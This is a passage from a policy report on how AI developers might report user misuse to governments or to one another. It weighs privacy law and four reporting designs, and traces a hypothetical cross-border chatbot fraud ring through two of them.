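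Part of the cause is the statute, which requires a report but leaves its contents to the company's "sole discretion". A law on AI misuse could require a few basic fields, such as the account's email address, its recent network addresses and the reason for suspicion. Political pressure may also help. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies, including Amazon and xAI. NCMEC has since written that all eight had significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

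Improving the quality of reports won't necessarily reduce their number. xAI (2026) told Grassley that it had filed over 135,000 reports in 2025 and already over 127,000 in 2026.

The CyberTipline has two advantages that a system for AI misuse would lack. First, countries largely agree on the crime. More than 80 have joined the Budapest Convention, which covers child abuse material, and nearly 50 have joined a separate convention on the sexual exploitation of children, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). Second, the evidence is easier to judge, because the picture itself is usually illegal. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to a list, which 78 companies were using at the end of 2025. No such list could identify the ring's messages, which differ for every victim and would be legal if the investment were real.

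### The privacy objection to mandatory reporting

If a government orders companies to report what their customers write, critics can argue that the government is searching private conversations without a warrant. In the US, this argument rests on the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable government searches. De Mello Barreto sets out both sides in a March 2025 commentary.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act against a challenge by banks, partly because the Act covered specific categories of transaction and did not give the government direct access to banks' records without legal process. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the court held that customers generally can't expect privacy in information they have voluntarily given to a bank. On that reasoning, a user who types a secret into a chatbot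 has given it to the developer and can't object if the developer reports it.

Courts have since become more protective of digital records. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that emails deserve more protection than ordinary business records, even when an outside company stores them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended protection to records of where a mobile phone has been. Courts applying that decision ask how revealing the data is, how much of a person's life it covers, and whether people can avoid creating it.

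Chatbot conversations are at least as revealing as a phone's location, and more and more people have them. The third point is weaker, because users choose what to type. But as AI becomes part of ordinary work software, avoiding AI may become as impractical as living without a phone.

The main reply is that a law can require companies to report misuse without requiring them to search for it. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, and a company that chooses to scan its own service is normally a private party. Federal appeals courts have rejected challenges to the CyberTipline law for this reason, including in *United States v. Rosenow*, where the court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A similar law for AI would probably survive a challenge, but a law requiring developers to monitor every conversation would be much riskier.

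If companies must report only what they find, some may stop looking, and criminals would then do best to use the developer that looks least. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon told NCMEC that it had designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user. This may be a sensible way to protect privacy when scanning training data, but police cannot investigate a report without that information.

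Record-keeping rules like those for banks would give companies less reason to ignore misuse, but they would also raise the constitutional problem again. De Mello Barreto suggests limiting the rules to catastrophic threats, such as attempts to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Under this proposal, automated systems would flag only predefined warning signs. Companies could not send conversations in bulk and would delete records after a set time unless a warrant required otherwise. Police could not use the material for any other purpose, and users could sue over improper access.

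These safeguards seem reasonable, but they would exclude the fraud ring, because investment fraud, though it ruins people, isn't a catastrophe in this sense. A law that covered such fraud would have to let officials see far more conversations, nearly all of them about lesser crimes or no crime at all.

Even if courts upheld a duty to report, people who fear being reported might not ask a chatbot for help with an abusive partner or a drug problem. Most users of American chatbots live outside the US, where the Fourth Amendment may not protect them. European courts would uphold the duty only if they found it necessary and proportionate.

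### Four possible designs

Kolt et al. and O'Brien et al. published their proposals in the first half of 2024. Both proposals mainly cover reports about models rather than users. For example, a developer would report that its model could help design a pathogen or had failed a safety test. Adapting either proposal to misuse signals would mean adding personal data, which raises most of the legal problems described above.

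**National reporting units** would copy the financial system most closely. Each country would name an agency to receive misuse signals from developers, analyse them, and exchange them with other countries under rules like the Egmont principles. De Mello Barreto argues for something like the domestic part, a central reporting system to warn developers about users whom others have banned. The international exchange still seems to be more an analogy than a detailed proposal.

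Under this design, each government could refuse a political request before any data left the country, and officials could adopt rules that FIUs have tested. But a unit could receive more reports than it could read, as Germany's FIU did. Many countries would also have to pay for a unit even though they have no large developer to send it reports. They could save money by giving the work to their existing FIU, which has a secure network and analysts who know about fraud, though they may know little about malware.

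**A developers' club** could start sooner, because companies can agree on rules without waiting for legislation. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information only with developers that contribute it, to encourage participation. Developers would tell one another about risks, harms and safeguards, but would tell only governments how they built a model. They could remove their names from embarrassing reports, though a competitor might still guess the source. To show commitment, each developer could pay a deposit and get it back gradually if it took part in good faith.

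The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the nearest existing example, and critics find it too limited. Gekker and colleagues see gaps in who takes part, how deeply it deals with security, and how well it organises operational sharing. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, object that governments don't take part and that members lack the legal protection they need to share sensitive commercial information. Kolt and colleagues wanted governments and independent experts to receive reports too, so an agreement among companies alone would fall short of their proposal. The Forum agreement's reciprocity rule could also shut out a small developer that has little to contribute but badly needs the warnings.

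An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) would bring companies and security agencies together. Gekker and colleagues recommend one, or an equivalent body, because such centers have worked in finance, energy and healthcare. The experts who ranked better sharing second in importance ranked it sixth in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that two of the firms that employ contributors sell AI security services and could benefit from some of its other recommendations.

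Banerjee and Aarne want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up the center. Companies would report attacks, and the government would tell the companies which foreign groups were responsible. They point out that the AI-ISAC in the White House's 2025 plan is meant for critical infrastructure that uses AI, not for the companies that develop it. They also want the department to protect members from antitrust claims when they share details of attacks on AI training. The department doesn't enforce antitrust law, so it would probably need help from Congress or the antitrust authorities.

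O'Brien and colleagues were doubtful about an ISAC when senators suggested one in 2024. They thought a body covering every kind of AI risk might receive more reports than it could handle, and they preferred to keep dangerous information inside government. Membership is a bigger problem for sharing across borders. Banerjee and Aarne's proposed members are all American and include the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency. A Chinese developer would be very unlikely to join, and many European ones would hesitate.

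**An international clearinghouse** would receive reports from developers everywhere and forward them to the countries concerned. O'Brien and colleagues designed one for the US alone, a government office that would collect reports about dangerous capabilities, sort them, and alert the agencies that could act. In their example, a developer finds during training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The office tells the US cybersecurity agency, which checks the finding and helps fix the weaknesses before an adversary has a similar model. Although the example also mentions a threat to "other nations", the office warns only Americans.

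By one estimate, an office of 15 staff could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. An international version might well be affordable for rare and serious incidents. It could not examine everyday misuse as closely, because a single developer may ban more accounts in a week than the office could examine in a year.

The CyberTipline handles far more reports because it is largely automated and concerns one type of crime. NCMEC describes it as a global clearinghouse, but one country's law governs it. An international body would need a host country, and other governments would worry about what the host could read. The body would also be an obvious target for spies. Gekker and colleagues warn that a breach of any such system could increase the risks the system was meant to reduce.

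### The fraud ring under national reporting units

Even if the US, Germany and China each had an AI reporting unit and had agreed to rules like the Egmont Group's, the US would also need a new law letting developers give its unit account records and conversations. The Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots, would generally forbid this in a fraud case.

| Day | What is sent | Law that applies | Is China's approval needed? |
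|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The US developer sends the US unit the ring's email address, its network addresses and the conversations that name victims | The new US law | No |
| 3 (assumed) | The US unit sends the German unit the email address and the victims' names, and consents to their use by the police | The new US law and the units' own rules | No |
| 4 (assumed) | The German unit passes the information to the Munich police, who warn the victims | German law | No |
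| 7 (assumed) | The German unit asks the Chinese unit about the email address and the trading site's domain name | EU conditions for sending personal data abroad; US consent to pass on the email address | No |
| 10 (assumed) | The Chinese developer gives the Chinese unit its account record | Chinese domestic law | No, because the data stays in China |
| 49 (assumed) | The Chinese unit sends the German unit the account's registration details and network addresses | China's Data Security Law and privacy law | Yes |

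The victims get a warning on day 4, and some of them may not have known they were victims. This warning is the main benefit of the design, and it doesn't depend on China.

Under Egmont-style rules, the German unit can't ask every country about the email address. It can send the day 7 request only if it happens to find a reason to ask China, such as a conversation in which the ring mentions the Chinese model. Without one, the investigation of the Chinese account never starts.

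The reply would come by day 49 if the Chinese unit answered in full within 30 business days and approval took no extra time, but for FIUs 30 business days is only a target for a first response. If Chinese law allowed the unit to approve disclosures, it could do so by sending the reply. Otherwise it might have to ask another authority, and how long that would take is unknown. German prosecutors would still need mutual legal assistance to use the account record in court.

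### The fraud ring under a developers' club

Now suppose that no units exist, but both developers belong to an international club whose members use private set intersection to find suspects they have in common. The law is otherwise the same as today.

| Day | What is sent | Law that applies | Is China's approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Nothing yet; the Chinese developer applies to send a locked list of its customers abroad | China's privacy law and transfer rules | Probably, in the form of a security assessment |
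| 0 | Nothing; the US developer adds the ring's email address to its list of suspects | None that restricts it | No |
| 1 (assumed) | The developers exchange locked lists, and the US developer learns of the match | Chinese transfer rules; the US bulk data rule, if the lists cover enough Americans | No further approval, if the assessment covers it |
| 2 (assumed) | The US developer tells the Chinese developer which account matched and that it closed its own for breaking the rules on fraud | The Stored Communications Act, which allows companies to share customer records with other companies | No |
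| 5 (assumed) | The Chinese developer sends the US developer the trading site's domain name and the ring's network addresses | China's privacy law, which requires notice and consent unless an exception applies | No, because the recipient is a company |
| 6 (assumed) | The US developer sends the Munich police the ring's email address | The Stored Communications Act, which doesn't bar sending customer records to foreign police | No |
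| Unknown | The Chinese developer confirms to the Munich police that the same customer built the website | China's Data Security Law and privacy law | Yes |

The developers connect the two accounts within a week, without needing a clue that points to China. The club needs Chinese approval mainly at the start, when there is no emergency. The assessment is probably necessary because the list covers millions of customers and the privacy law may still apply even if the list is locked. The club should also charge no fee, to avoid falling under the US bulk data rule.

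The police do much worse. On day 6 they receive an email address with hardly any explanation. They already have the domain name but lack the record linking it to the address. The US developer could forward what it learned from the Chinese developer, but a standing arrangement to do so might conflict with China's blocking rule.

The victims' names, which reached Munich on day 4 under the other design, stay in California with the conversations. The Munich police would have to get the names through mutual legal assistance, which could take many months. In the meantime, both developers can close the ring's accounts, but the ring can open new ones under another address or switch to a model it runs itself.
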